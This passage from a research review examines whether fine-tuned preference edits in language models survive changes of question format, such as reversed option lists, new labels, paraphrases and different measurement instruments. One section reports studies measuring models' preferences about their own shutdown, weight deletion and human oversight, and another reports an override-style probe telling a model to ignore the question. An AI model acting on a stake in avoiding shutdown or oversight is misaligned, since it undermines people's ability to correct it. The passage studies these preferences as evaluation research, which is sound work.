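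Confusion about the letters probably doesn't fully explain the shrinkage with lettered options. The trained models averaged 74.7 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four lettered options, so they could use letters. However, the MMLU prompts included five worked examples, and the opinion questions had none.

A second defence is that all models are sensitive to order. Liu and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models that hadn't been through the opinion training. With the reversed list, the models' answers differed from those they gave under the other templates on 47 to 51 per cent of questions, compared with 36 to 39 per cent for the numbered template used in training. Liu and colleagues are right to infer that the problem is shared, but a shared bias would push all eleven models in the same direction and wouldn't make a rising line fall. For the line to fall, training on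 different answers must have given the models different preferences for answer positions.

The better reason for caution is that the three base models started with no working link between an answer's text and its number. Before any training, they picked the first option almost every time. Training had to build that link, but each question always listed its answers in the same order, so learning which position to pick for each question lowered the loss just as well as learning which opinion to pick. An instruction-tuned model can already match an answer to its number. Liu and colleagues repeated the training from instruction-tuned versions and again found the overshoot, but that comparison was about the training mix. Their reversed-list results for instruction-tuned models come from models without the opinion training. Most preference edits start from instruction-tuned models, so they may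 hold up better when the answer order changes.

The usual checks did not reveal any of this. The overshoot persisted across three random seeds, with full fine-tuning instead of a lighter method, and with up to five general-knowledge questions mixed in for every opinion question. The trained opinions also appeared to resist pressure. In Llama models that kept a clear party lean through later training, adding a sentence that endorsed the other side's answer flipped about 1 per cent of answers, and an instruction to ignore the question and give the other side's number flipped 7 per cent. However, reversing the list of answers can make the same kind of model switch sides.

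### Passing the change to another model

The study also includes a distillation experiment, in which a smaller student model learns from a teacher's answers. The teachers were Llama models with opposite leanings on the opinion questions. They answered 5,000 questions from each of WinoGrande, MMLU and GSM8K (school mathematics problems with written solutions), and students from three model families trained on those answers. The students' training data contained no opinion questions.

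Students of opposite teachers then differed on the opinion questions in the same direction as their teachers. This happened whether the training answers were numbers, letters or worked solutions, so Liu and colleagues argue that numeric labels alone can't explain the transfer.

The students' training data varied in format, but the only test format reported for them was the numbered survey question. The students may have learned an opinion from the teacher, or a tendency to choose particular positions in a numbered list. The worked mathematics solutions make the second explanation less obvious, since they contain no options to choose from, but they don't rule it out. Testing the students on the reversed list would help to decide between the two.

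The transfer was also small. On the questions covered by training, the teachers differed by 62.8 points on average and their students by 1.5 to 5.6 points, or roughly 2 to 9 per cent as much.

### Two edits to Llama 3.1 8B

Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Language models played the citizens, using profiles drawn from US census data, and Llama was trained to match the proportion of them choosing each option. This raised its agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent of test comparisons, removing about two-thirds of the disagreements. Its political bias also fell, which Mazeika and colleagues describe as significant generalisation.

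That is generalisation to other outcomes. Their standard method pools the answers from both orders. This stops a simple preference for A from raising the score, but not a habit of giving the favoured outcome's letter, and it hides how much the answers differed between the two orders. In describing the edit, they report no separate figures for each order, and none for new labels or a new wording. Accuracy based on majority votes also doesn't measure how strongly the model prefers its choice.

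Mazeika and colleagues report one result from their open questions. The model named the option with the highest fitted utility 36.6 per cent of the time before the edit and 30.0 per cent afterwards. They take this to mean that the model mostly still uses its utilities when it answers freely.

The scores of 30.0 and 36.6 measure how closely free answers follow a ranking, not how far the edit moved those answers, so dividing one by the other does not give a retention ratio. If the edit left most of the options in the open questions at their old ranks, the score could stay almost the same even if none of the assembly's views appeared in the model's free text. A more informative test would take the questions where the edit changed the top-ranked option and count how often the free answer switched to the new one.

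Buchanan and Foster's two risk edits target specific values of $\beta$, the model's risk aversion, and both came close to their targets on new portfolios in the trained wording. The 70 to 30 split in their early version shows that a model can meet such a target and still have a clear order bias.

The obvious next test would be the compact table that changed the unedited model's $\beta$ so much, from 0.0091 to 0.00015. But its result would be easy to misread. Suppose the stronger of the two risk edits worked perfectly, and the model showed its trained value of 0.00456 in the table as well. Treating the unedited model as the control, the edit effects would be

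$$E_{\text{trained}} = 0.00456 - 0.0091 \approx -0.0045$$

$$E_{\text{table}} = 0.00456 - 0.00015 \approx +0.0044$$

The retention ratio would be about −0.97, which looks exactly like a pure format artifact. For the near-neutral edit, with a trained value of 0.000087, the same perfect result would give a ratio of less than 1 per cent. To get a ratio of 1, the first edit would have to produce a $\beta$ of about −0.0044 in the table, which means a risk-seeking model.

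These edits aim at a fixed level, but the ratio assumes that an edit should shift the score by the same amount in every format. Here the table layout alone moves the unedited model past one target and almost to the other. For an edit with an absolute target, the developer should report the edited model's score in each format as well as the ratio. A $\beta$ near 0.0045 in both layouts would be good evidence that the edit worked, whatever the ratio was.

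### From conversations to direct questions

The opinion training and both sets of Llama edits started from questions with listed options. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, instead trained models on conversations of several turns in which a speaker stated liberal or conservative beliefs. It then tested the models with direct political questions, questions about their broader worldview, and a separate task that measures gender bias. The ideological shift weakened as the questions moved further in meaning from the training material, but it still affected the gender bias task.

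The change began in conversation, so a habit tied to option letters can't explain it. This makes it some of the better evidence that fine-tuning can alter answers in formats other than the one used in training. It doesn't provide a retention ratio, though, because the further questions differed from the training data in both topic and format, and either difference could have weakened the effect. Separating the two would require asking for the same opinion in conversation, as a lettered choice and on a scale.

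In a second experiment from the same study, the researchers trained models on invented documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis, written to look like ordinary pre-training text. The models' sentiment changed on closely related questions, but their answers to loosely related questions and their behaviour on separate tasks did not. The researchers conclude that training on stated preferences spreads to later actions more readily than training on beliefs presented as facts. The format of the training data may therefore affect how widely a change generalises, and a change trained on thousands of one-letter answers may not generalise as widely as one trained on conversations. No experiment here compares these two formats directly.

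### What an option-order control can catch

The clearest case of a gain that depends on the order of the answer options comes from a study that wasn't about preferences. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) fine-tuned three models that answer questions about images. Each training question had one right answer and two hard negatives, which are wrong answers that differ from the right one in a small way, such as "left of" instead of "right of". He then tested the models on 555 questions about spatial relations from CV-Bench, an independent benchmark, and asked each question with its two options in both orders.

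The table gives accuracy in per cent. The published averages over the two orders determine most of the reversed figures, which are rounded here.

| Model | Benchmark's order | Gain | Reversed order | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 60.0 to 66.7 | +6.7 | about 55 to 55 | about 0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 64.1 to 88.7 | +24.6 | about 62 to 83 | about +22 |
| Idefics2-8B | 68.5 to 69.3 | +0.8 | about 59 to 70 | about +11 |

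Fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 showed a clear improvement in the benchmark's order, significant in all three training runs, but none in the reversed order. Averaged over both orders, the gain was 3.2 points, about half the gain in the benchmark's order. The formula for the share due to content gives about one half when the retention ratio is near zero. That half of the gain seems to be real, because the fine-tuned model did no better than chance when Chodavarapu replaced the images with plain grey.

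Idefics2 shows the opposite error. The benchmark's order hid a gain of 11 points, because the untrained model already favoured the right slot there and fine-tuning removed the imbalance. Its retention ratio would be about 14, on a denominator that can't be told apart from zero. For LLaVA-NeXT the ratio is about 0.9. Three models with the same training data and the same loss thus give three quite different answers, and nobody could have guessed one from another. (The "original" order here belongs to the benchmark. In the training questions the right answer appeared in random positions.)

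Changing the type of answer mattered more than changing the order of the options. After training on spatial questions alone, LLaVA-NeXT gained 24.3 points on the two-option questions, averaged over both orders, but only 3.1 on true-or-false statements about spatial relations. LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2 gained 6.9 and 4.9 points on the two-option questions and nothing on the true-or-false statements. Chodavarapu concludes that the gain is largely tied to the multiple-choice format. The two benchmarks also use different images and questions, so comparing them isolates the effect of format less well than altering the same questions would.

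The true-or-false test exposed another artifact. After training that included other types of question, LLaVA-1.5 answered "true" to at least 92 per cent of the statements, whether "true" was option A or option B. Negating statements would remove this bias from the model's score on a set of true statements, but swapping the options would not, because the bias is toward the word "true" rather than toward a particular option letter.

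He also ran a control that preference researchers could copy. He trained some models only on questions about colours, counts and parts of objects, in the same three-option format but with no spatial questions. LLaVA-1.5 gained nothing from this on spatial relations. LLaVA-NeXT gained 3.3 points, about 14 per cent of its gain from spatial training, and Idefics2 gained 2.3 points, or 47 per cent. For Idefics2, almost half of the apparent benefit of spatial training may therefore come from practice with three-option questions.

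LLaVA-1.5 lost half of its accuracy gain after the swap, even though these questions have right answers that a better model should find in any format. Accuracy isn't the same as preference, but a gain in accuracy should, if anything, be more likely to survive a swap than a new preference between a kayak and a parrot.

### Which format changes researchers have tested on edits

Set against the altered versions, the experiments on opinions and preferences leave large gaps.

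| Altered version | Test on a fine-tuned model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New symbols | Liu and colleagues, letters for numbers | Slightly weaker after supervised fine-tuning, much weaker on other paths |
| Place and label changed separately | None | |
| Two outcomes in swapped order | Buchanan and Foster, identical portfolios | Strong slot bias in an early edit, close to none in a later one |
| Reworded question | Liu and colleagues, two new openings | Nearly unchanged |
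| Reworded outcomes | None | |
| Reversed numbers | Liu and colleagues, reversed list | Effect reversed in most cases |
| Negation | None | |
| Open response | Mazeika and colleagues, open questions | Doesn't measure how far the edit carried over |

None of these studies tested one edit on all five altered versions. Nie and colleagues trained on ratings and tested on moral judgements, so they changed the task as well as the format.

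The existing results fit the first reading of a shrunken effect better than its rivals. If models held a stable opinion beneath noisy answers, reversing a list might weaken the trained change but shouldn't reverse it. The idea of constructed preferences also doesn't explain why a political opinion would depend on whether its answer is printed first or last. But the reversal comes from one study of base models, which were trained with every list in the same order. That setup is close to the one most likely to teach a model to choose answers by position. The effects of the ideological fine-tuning did extend beyond the format of its training data, which is evidence against the first reading.

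It is not yet known whether edits to instruction-tuned models carry over to other question formats or stay in the format they were trained in. Testing this would be inexpensive, because several laboratories have already done the training and an altered format needs only new prompts. Open-response questions would be the most useful format to add, because they are the only one a model can't pass through a habit tied to numbers, letters or positions in a list, and because the current evidence on them is the weakest.

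## How much an effect would shrink if the preference had really changed

A retention ratio of 40 per cent is hard to judge without knowing what ratio a real change of preference would have produced. Measuring this directly would require an edit already known to have changed the model's preference, and nobody has one. The nearest substitute is a difference between two unedited models in how much they favour an outcome, since that difference arose in ordinary training. If it shrinks when the question format changes, an edit effect that shrinks by the same proportion has held up equally well.

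### Fifteen outcomes and five instruments

Hung collected the most relevant data in August 2026. His 15 outcomes all concern the models themselves, such as shutdown, deletion of their weights, human oversight, criticism and repetitive work. He put each outcome to eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, five times through each of five instruments (his word for prompt formats that measure a preference):

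- a forced choice between two described states
- a game in which the model collects points but one option carries a cost, stated in numbers, and the score is the level at which the model stops taking the points
- the same game with the cost described in words
- a direct question about how much of one outcome is worth how much of another
- a request to predict which of two outcomes the model is about to choose

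The five kinds of score have different units, so he rescaled them to give the outcomes an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for each model and instrument. He then applied generalisability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. It treats each score as one sample from all the measurements a researcher could have taken, and divides the variance of the scores among the conditions that produced them.

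| Source of variance | Share | Meaning | In an edit effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 17.9% | All models favour some outcomes over others | Cancels |
| Instrument and outcome | 29.7% | An instrument raises or lowers an outcome for all models | Cancels |
| Model and outcome | 2.7% | Two models differ whichever instrument is used | Stays in every format |
| Model, instrument and outcome | 18.6% | Two models differ on some instruments only | Changes with the format |
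| Repeats | 31.1% | Answers vary when the same question is asked again | Averages out |

The last column is inferred. Anything two models share cancels out of an edit effect, so nearly half of the variance in this table is irrelevant to retention.

Hung's main result compares the two sources that distinguish one model from another. Their variances are 0.0279 for the difference that holds across instruments and 0.1963 for the difference that depends on the instrument:

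$$\frac{0.1963}{0.1963 + 0.0279} = 0.876$$

The instrument accounted for 87.6 per cent of the differences between the models' preferences, not of all the variation in their answers.

He also calculated a generalisability coefficient, the proportion of the variance in a measured set of preferences that new instruments and new repeats would reproduce. With $n_i$ instruments and $n_r$ repeats, it is

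$$G = \frac{0.0279}{0.0279 + \dfrac{0.1963}{n_i} + \dfrac{0.3279}{n_i n_r}}$$

The coefficient is 0.348 for five instruments with five repeats each, and 0.051 for one instrument used once. Asking the same question more often helps little. Five repeats on one instrument raise the coefficient to 0.096, and by this formula no number of repeats could raise it above 0.124. Going from five instruments to ten raises it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments.

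Instruments with nearly the same question agreed closely. Forced choice and the prediction of a choice ranked the outcomes almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, and the two points games correlated at 0.86. But forced choice had a correlation of 0.01 with the numerical game and −0.29 with the verbal one. Hung averaged over all eight models before calculating these correlations, so they mostly reflect effects that the models share, which would cancel out of an edit effect. They are a good reason not to compare raw scores from a choice and a points game, but a developer can't use them to estimate how much of an edit effect to expect in a new format.

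### From two models to one edit

An edited model and its sham edit can be treated as two models in Hung's design. Suppose that two models differ by 1.0 on some outcome when measured with one instrument. With the noise between repeats averaged out, the best straight-line prediction of their difference on another instrument is

$$\frac{0.0279}{0.0279 + 0.1963} \approx 0.12$$

An ordinary difference between two models has an expected retention ratio of about 12 per cent. By that standard, the parrot edit did well, with a ratio of 40 per cent.

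Hung doesn't draw this conclusion, and 12 per cent is probably too low a standard for an edit. The five models in his main analysis largely agreed about the 15 outcomes, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95, so there was little lasting difference to measure. An edit is meant to create a large difference on one chosen outcome, so the outcomes on which his models clearly differed are a better guide. Hung analysed each outcome separately, and applying the same calculation to those results gives an expected retention ratio for each.

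| Outcome | Generalisability coefficient | Expected retention |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 0.894 | 77% |
| Criticism | 0.769 | 67% |
| Properties of a successor model | 0.746 | 44% |
| Engaging work | 0.624 | 38% |
| Repetitive work | 0.460 | 19% |
| Shutdown | 0.305 | 13% |
| Weight deletion, less computing power, leaving a distressing conversation, memory between conversations | 0.000 | 0% |

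A zero here means that Hung found no consistent difference between the models across instruments. It doesn't show that the models are indifferent to losing their memory. The figure of 77 per cent is probably somewhat too high, because it is the highest of 15 estimates, each based on only five models.

Even a perfectly preserved difference would seem to shrink a little in this design, because the instruments convert preferences into scores with unequal precision. Hung simulated 200 studies in which each artificial model answered all five instruments from a single set of preferences. The share that appeared to depend on the instrument still averaged 27.8 per cent. By the same calculation as before, a perfectly preserved difference would appear to keep about 72 per cent of its size. The highest share in any simulation was 44.2 per cent, about half of the 87.6 per cent he measured, so imprecise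 scoring can't explain most of the loss.

Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3 are the pair of models in the study most like an edited model and its control, because they share base weights and differ only in their later training. Their preferences had a correlation of just 0.05. But Hermes gave usable answers to only 37.1 per cent of the questions, and it correlated weakly with every other model too, so the result may be mostly noise.

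Hung's study is a single-author preprint from a research sprint, and its main figures leave out Claude, Llama and Hermes. Claude had answered zero to every scored question about exchange rates, which left no preferences to compare. Gemini did the same on 96 per cent of those questions but stayed in the analysis. When scores hardly vary, rescaling magnifies the few that differ, which could exaggerate the effect of the instrument. But the estimate stayed between 78 and 93 per cent when he dropped each instrument or model in turn.

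Another problem with the verbal points game is that its source described only unpleasant outcomes, so Hung had to write the wording for the pleasant ones himself. If he got the direction wrong, that would explain both negative correlations between instruments, including the −0.29. Without the verbal game, the estimate is still at least 81 per cent.

Hung used one wording per instrument, which is the most important limit for preference edits. His figures apply to a change from a choice to a different kind of measurement, not to new labels, a new order or a paraphrase.

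### The same choice in other words

Buchanan and Foster gave their portfolio choices to 12 unedited models, seven open-weight and five closed, which provides a baseline for paraphrases. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, all 12 models preferred it every time after correction for position. A large difference in value therefore still determines the preference after an irrelevant change such as swapping the options.

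The same models were much less reliable when neither option was better. Buchanan and Foster offered each model two identical portfolios and scored the result from 0, when one label gets all the probability, to 1, when the split is even. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.84, but nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two. The average score for Gemma 4 31B on that test corresponds to a shift of about 2.7 in the log-odds, more than the whole parrot effect of 2.0. A developer who adds a "neither" option to an altered version may therefore also change how strongly the model prefers one of the original options.

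Models also differ greatly in how strongly utility affects their choices. A difference of one unit of utility moved the log-odds by 0.039 in Llama 3.1 8B and by 1.48 in Gemma 4 31B, nearly forty times as much. With that difference, Llama would pick the higher-utility option 51 per cent of the time and Gemma 81 per cent, so a baseline from one model is of little use for another.

A retention ratio depends on how much this sharpness changes within one model when the wording changes. Buchanan and Foster repeated the test with a compact table and with a neutral rewording. Dividing each model's sharpness in the new wording by its sharpness in the standard wording gives the share of a real preference gap that would remain in the new wording.

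| Model | Compact table | Neutral rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 80% | 95% |
| Qwen3-8B | 105% | 60% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78% | 99% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 118% | 113% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 95% | 133% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 120% |

The median is 95 per cent, and only two of the 14 figures are below 75 per cent. A parrot edit that keeps 40 per cent of its effect after a simple rewording has lost a larger share than any of these preferences did. The comparison covers only one topic and two new wordings, and it leaves out changes in what the models prefer, such as the fall in risk aversion that the compact table caused in Llama 3.1 8B. But it gives a much stricter standard than Hung's 12 per cent.

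Changing the labels seems to matter even less. Buchanan and Foster also replaced A and B with randomly chosen tokens and report no meaningful difference, although they don't publish the figures.

### Fifty paraphrases and five kinds of menu

Two rewordings are too few to show how bad an unlucky paraphrase might be. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used 50 rewordings. They had a language model repeatedly paraphrase "Which of these two names do you prefer?" They then asked five models to choose between two numbers, two first names or two invented cities, and presented each pair in both orders.

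Averaged over all the wordings, the models chose the larger number 70 to 79 per cent of the time, and most of them favoured names beginning with a vowel. Individual wordings changed the strength of some preferences and reversed the direction of others. Differences between the wordings were larger than chance would explain in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and topic for which Blumer and colleagues report a test, and both exceptions involved Gemini 3 Flash. Wording accounted for 1 to 20 per cent of the variance and noise for most of the rest, so the typical paraphrase had little effect, though a few had large effects.

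The most extreme wording was "which one would you put first?" Gemini 2.5 Flash responded by putting names and cities in alphabetical order, which would be a sensible answer to a question about sorting. With numbers, this wording also gave the most consistent results. Only 0.2 per cent of choices conflicted with the best single ranking, compared with about a third for "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" A developer who chose the paraphrase with the most consistent results would therefore have chosen one that no longer measured preferences.

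A rewording test should therefore use several paraphrases and calculate a separate ratio for each. If one ratio in ten is far below the others, that paraphrase is a more likely cause than the edit.

In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) varied the format of a more practical question, whether an AI agent should carry out an action or check with the user first. Ten models judged 48 short scenarios in five formats: a menu of four responses, the same menu with the order of its options balanced, a concise version, one written like a policy, and an open question. Pochampally measured how much each model's share of answers in favour of acting changed between formats. The largest change ranged from 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B, and the format with the largest effect differed from model to model.

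Such a shift affects retention only if it differs between the edited model and the control. Suppose an edit raises the share of "act" answers from 40 to 60 per cent in the trained format. If an open question then lowers the edited model's share by 15 points and the control's by 5, the effect falls from 20 points to 10, with no change in either model's preferences. Two copies of one model should react to a format more similarly than Claude and GPT-OSS do, but fine-tuning on thousands of items in a single format could make the copies react differently.

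Pochampally also found that the more often a model gave the same answer when asked the same question again, the less its answers tended to change between formats (a rank correlation of −0.73 across the ten models). A developer can run this simple check on the control before training anything, and low consistency is a sign that answers may change with the format.

### Shrinkage in education trials

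Effects on people also shrink when the test changes, even when the people have learned something. In *How Methodological Features Affect Effect Sizes in Education*, Cheung and Slavin (2016) analysed 645 studies of preschool, reading, mathematics and science programmes and found that effects were roughly twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent tests. In *Making Sense of Effect Sizes*, Wolf and Harbatkin (2023) also found larger effects on tests made by experimenters, using studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government database of education research. The difference remained after they accounted for study quality and programme type.

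This is a weak reason for a developer to accept an edit that loses half of its effect on altered questions. An independent reading test usually covers material that the programme never taught, so part of the loss comes from new content. An altered question keeps the same outcomes and changes only one feature of how they are presented. That is more like giving a pupil the experimenters' own test again with the answer options in another order, and nobody would expect the reordering to halve the gain.

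### How much shrinkage to excuse

The evidence from unedited models supports a different allowance for each kind of change.

| Change to the question | What a real preference might keep | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New symbols for the options | Nearly everything | Buchanan and Foster, random labels |
| New wording, same type of answer | 53 to 133%, median 95% | Buchanan and Foster, seven models |
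| A different kind of measurement | 0 to 77%, depending on the outcome | Hung, five models |

If the preference really changed, a ratio of 40 per cent is therefore hard to explain with new symbols, suspicious after a rewording, and unremarkable after a move from forced choices to ratings or free text. An effect that persists in open responses is strong evidence against a format habit, but fading there is weaker evidence for one, because the effect may have faded for the same reasons that natural preferences do.

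The last row would excuse a large drop in the effect, but a developer who defends an edit with Hung's figures concedes part of the constructed-preference view. If the differences between models mostly disappear when the instrument changes, those models may contain little that deserves to be called a valuation, as that view holds.

None of these ranges can replace a baseline from the model being edited. The sensitivity correction provides one by comparing the target outcome with preferences that the edit left alone, which requires asking a few more questions.

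### Why noise doesn't reverse an effect

A negative retention ratio needs a different explanation. Suppose that a model's log-odds of choosing the parrot in format $f$ are

$$L_f = c_f\,v + b_f$$

where $v$ is its valuation, $b_f$ is any bias that the format adds and $c_f$ is the format sensitivity. If the edited model and the control share $c_f$ and $b_f$, the edit effect is $c_f$ times the difference in their valuations. An insensitive format has a $c_f$ close to zero, which can make the effect almost vanish. It can't make the effect negative, because $c_f$ would have to be below zero, and then the model would be choosing what it values less.

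Misreading could do that, but only on a large scale. If a model reads a share $m$ of the questions backwards, its probability of choosing the parrot changes from $P$ to $P'$, where

$$P' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2m)\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

An effect measured in probabilities shrinks to 40 per cent of its original size if the model misreads 30 per cent of the questions, and to zero if it misreads half. A ratio of −0.5 would require the model to misread three questions in four, and a model that did so would fail the items with obvious answers. Chance can also produce a negative estimate when the true effect is small, so a reversal counts only if it holds across items and training runs.

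Without any artifact, the effect of a real change can reverse only if the two models lose different amounts of sensitivity. Suppose the control values the parrot at 2 and the edited model values it at 3, and both have a sensitivity of 1 in the trained format, so the effect is 1. If a new wording lowers the control's sensitivity to 0.9 and the edited model's to 0.5, their scores become 1.8 and 1.5, and the effect is −0.3. Dividing each model's score by its own sensitivity before subtracting gives 1 again.

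A new wording can also change what a model prefers. For example, a model might have to choose between a portfolio that returns 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 and one that returns 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 40. Buchanan and Foster's estimates for the unedited Llama 3.1 8B imply that it picks the safer portfolio about 59 per cent of the time when the choice is written in full sentences and 48 per cent when it is in the compact table. The table seems to make the model give less weight to risk. Similarly, if an edit had taught a model that parrots are good company but a lot of work, a wording that stressed the work could turn a positive effect into a negative one.

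If a preference reliably reverses when the question is reworded, the reversal isn't noise, but either a format artifact or a constructed preference could have caused it. Listing the same answers in reverse order, with no change in wording, gives the model no new reason to weigh the outcomes differently, so a tendency to choose by position or number is still the best explanation of the reversal Liu and colleagues found.

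## What the test still shows when training already varies the format

Developers can try to prevent format artifacts by training on shuffled orders, several sets of labels and many wordings, so that the model has fewer shortcuts that lower the loss. But once the model has trained on a format, testing on that format can no longer show whether the effect reaches unfamiliar ones.

### What each kind of variation removes

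Suppose the developer wants the model to choose the parrot every time, and the parrot always comes first. A model that simply picks the first option with probability $q$ has a loss of $-\ln q$, which falls towards zero as the habit grows. If the parrot comes first in only half of the items, the average loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln q - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at $q = 0.5$, where it is 0.69, the same as for random guessing. At $q = 0.9$ it is 1.20, compared with 0.11 when the parrot always comes first. Consistently favoring one position therefore no longer reduces the training loss.

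Each option has to come first equally often within each set of labels and each wording, not just overall. If the parrot always comes first when the labels are X and Y, the model can still learn to favour the first option whenever those labels appear.

Changing the labels during training makes the model read them. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trained models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with prompts that always called the moves up, down, left and right. When test prompts renamed the moves 1 to 4, success rose briefly during training and then fell almost to zero. When the researchers scored replies to the renamed prompts by the old names, success was close to its level in the trained format. The models could still solve the puzzle, but they ignored the move names in the prompt, which had never varied in training.

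Lin and colleagues then named the moves with four random words in each training example and stated their meanings in the prompt. Success improved markedly with unseen names but collapsed when scored by the old names. A developer can run a similar check on a question labelled K and R by measuring how much probability the edited model still gives to A and B, which aren't options in the prompt.

Liu and colleagues trained on 25 variants of each question that kept its meaning. Varying the wording helps a model handle new wording, but that alone doesn't stop it from choosing answers by position.

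| Varied in training | Habit that no longer lowers the loss | Habit that still does |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Favouring one position | Giving the parrot's letter |
| Labels | Favouring one letter, or relying on A and B | Copying the label next to the parrot |
| Question wording | Reacting to one exact question | Choosing the parrot in any two-option question |
| Outcome wording | Reacting to one exact description | Choosing anything about parrots from a list |

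Even with all four kinds of variation, a model can succeed by learning to choose parrots from lists. Varying the answer type as well would remove that habit, and might also keep fine-tuning from hurting performance on unrelated questions. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes a model that did worse on general-knowledge questions after fine-tuning on opinion surveys. One hypothesis is that training on lettered answers disrupted how the model used letters elsewhere.

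### How a format stops being held out

If the edit trains on both orders, a retention ratio near 1 on the swapped order shows only that training worked in both. The model may value the parrot more, or it may have learned which position to pick for each question in each order, which takes two facts per question instead of one. With two orders, four label pairs and 20 wordings, each item has 160 versions, and learning a separate answer for each is much harder than learning one rule for all of them. But that rule could still be to choose the parrot from any list, whether or not the model values it more.

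A low ratio on a trained format is still informative, because unfamiliarity with the format can't explain the weaker effect. Since training now uses several formats, the denominator $E_{\text{trained}}$ becomes the average edit effect across all of them.

A format used to choose a checkpoint also stops being independent evidence, because whether an edit passes can depend on when training stops. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a developer who tracked success on the renamed moves and stopped at the peak would have kept a model unlike the final checkpoint. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for training on long written reasoning, where performance outside the training domain first fell, then recovered and surpassed the original model's.

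The same happens when a developer tests an edit on a held-out format, sees it fail, adjusts the training and tests again. If an inadequate edit has a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of seven independent attempts passes is $1 - 0.9^7$, or 52 per cent. Repeated attempts on the same items share some of their errors, which lowers that figure, but the developer also learns from each failure what to change. After several rounds, the developer has fitted the edit to the held-out format, even though the training data contained no items in that format.

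### Whether varied training reaches new formats

Evidence is mixed on whether training on some formats reliably makes a model robust to all of them, and it comes from tasks with right answers. If such training did reliably work, losing a few held-out formats would matter little.

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of making eight small open-weight models less sensitive to format. They used 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks and varied the capitals, spacing, separators and option labels. For each task, they measured the spread, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of ten formats. Fine-tuning on varied formats gave much higher accuracy than showing an untuned model two worked examples. But it significantly reduced the spread in only one model, made no clear difference in six and increased it in one. Adding a consistency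 loss, which penalises a model for answering differently when the format changes, produced lower accuracy and a larger spread than varied training alone.

They also tested the fine-tuned models under two kinds of distribution shift, where the test data differ from the training data. In the first, the test formats combined familiar components in new ways, such as a separator and a label style that had never appeared together. Accuracy and spread hardly changed, but the researchers note that they could conclude little from this because varied training hadn't reliably reduced the spread. In the second, they trained the models on about 50,000 short-answer examples from another dataset, and accuracy on the original tasks fell below the level reached with two worked examples. They acknowledge that different data or settings might have worked better.

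The comparison with worked examples is demanding, because *POSIX* (2024) found that a single example can make a model much less sensitive to changes in the prompt. The comparison also leaves out a model fine-tuned on one format, so it can't show how much varying the format contributed.

In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four base models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of task, with their own prompt templates. For Llama 3.2 1B, training on several templates instead of one raised the score on the worst template from 0.21 to 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 1. But for Llama 3.1 8B, several of the methods they tested lowered the worst score, and across methods the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40 to 57 per cent of performance.

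Their results for a consistency loss show that familiar data can be misleading. On validation data, both Llama models trained with this loss changed their answers less between templates than models trained by any other method. On the new tasks this advantage disappeared, and for the 1B model the consistency loss was the worst of the methods that used several templates.

Other results are more encouraging. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) trained models towards their own majority answer across five or ten formats, then tested them on formats they hadn't seen. The models' answers became more consistent across the new formats, and training on more formats generally helped. *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* (2025) also reports greater stability from varied prompts, but on only one task, labelling table columns.

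Some of the disagreement may come from what each study varied. A model has to use the random names in the Sokoban prompts to succeed, but a dash in place of a colon adds no information, so training gives the model no particular reason to handle it well. Labels and order in a preference question resemble the random names, because the model has to identify which option is the parrot before it can answer. Training on varied labels and orders may therefore generalize to new ones better than training on varied phrasing generalizes to new phrasing, but nobody seems to have tested this on preference edits.

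Sadrieh and Štefánik's advice needs a similar adjustment. They found that different templates pushed 57 to 64 per cent of the model's weights in conflicting directions, and that putting every template of an example in the same batch worked poorly. They recommend using one template per batch or shuffling all templates and examples at random. But when the templates differ in the order of two outcomes, some of that conflict is useful. One order pushes the model towards the first option and the other pushes it towards the second. These pushes should cancel, so putting both orders in the same batch seems safer.

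An average over wordings can also hide failures on particular items. A related thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), attributes 54 per cent of the variability in scores on individual examples to the interaction between the phrasing and the example. A wording that works well for the parrot and the kayak may work badly for the parrot and a bicycle.

### Steady answers and real traits

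Varied training is meant to make a model's answers steadier. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) give a good reason not to treat that steadiness as evidence of a lasting change. They fine-tuned five models on personal essays, each labelled high or low on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as openness and extraversion. They then gave the models a personality questionnaire with answers as numbers, phrases or letters. The prompt told the model which of the 32 possible combinations of high and low traits to adopt.

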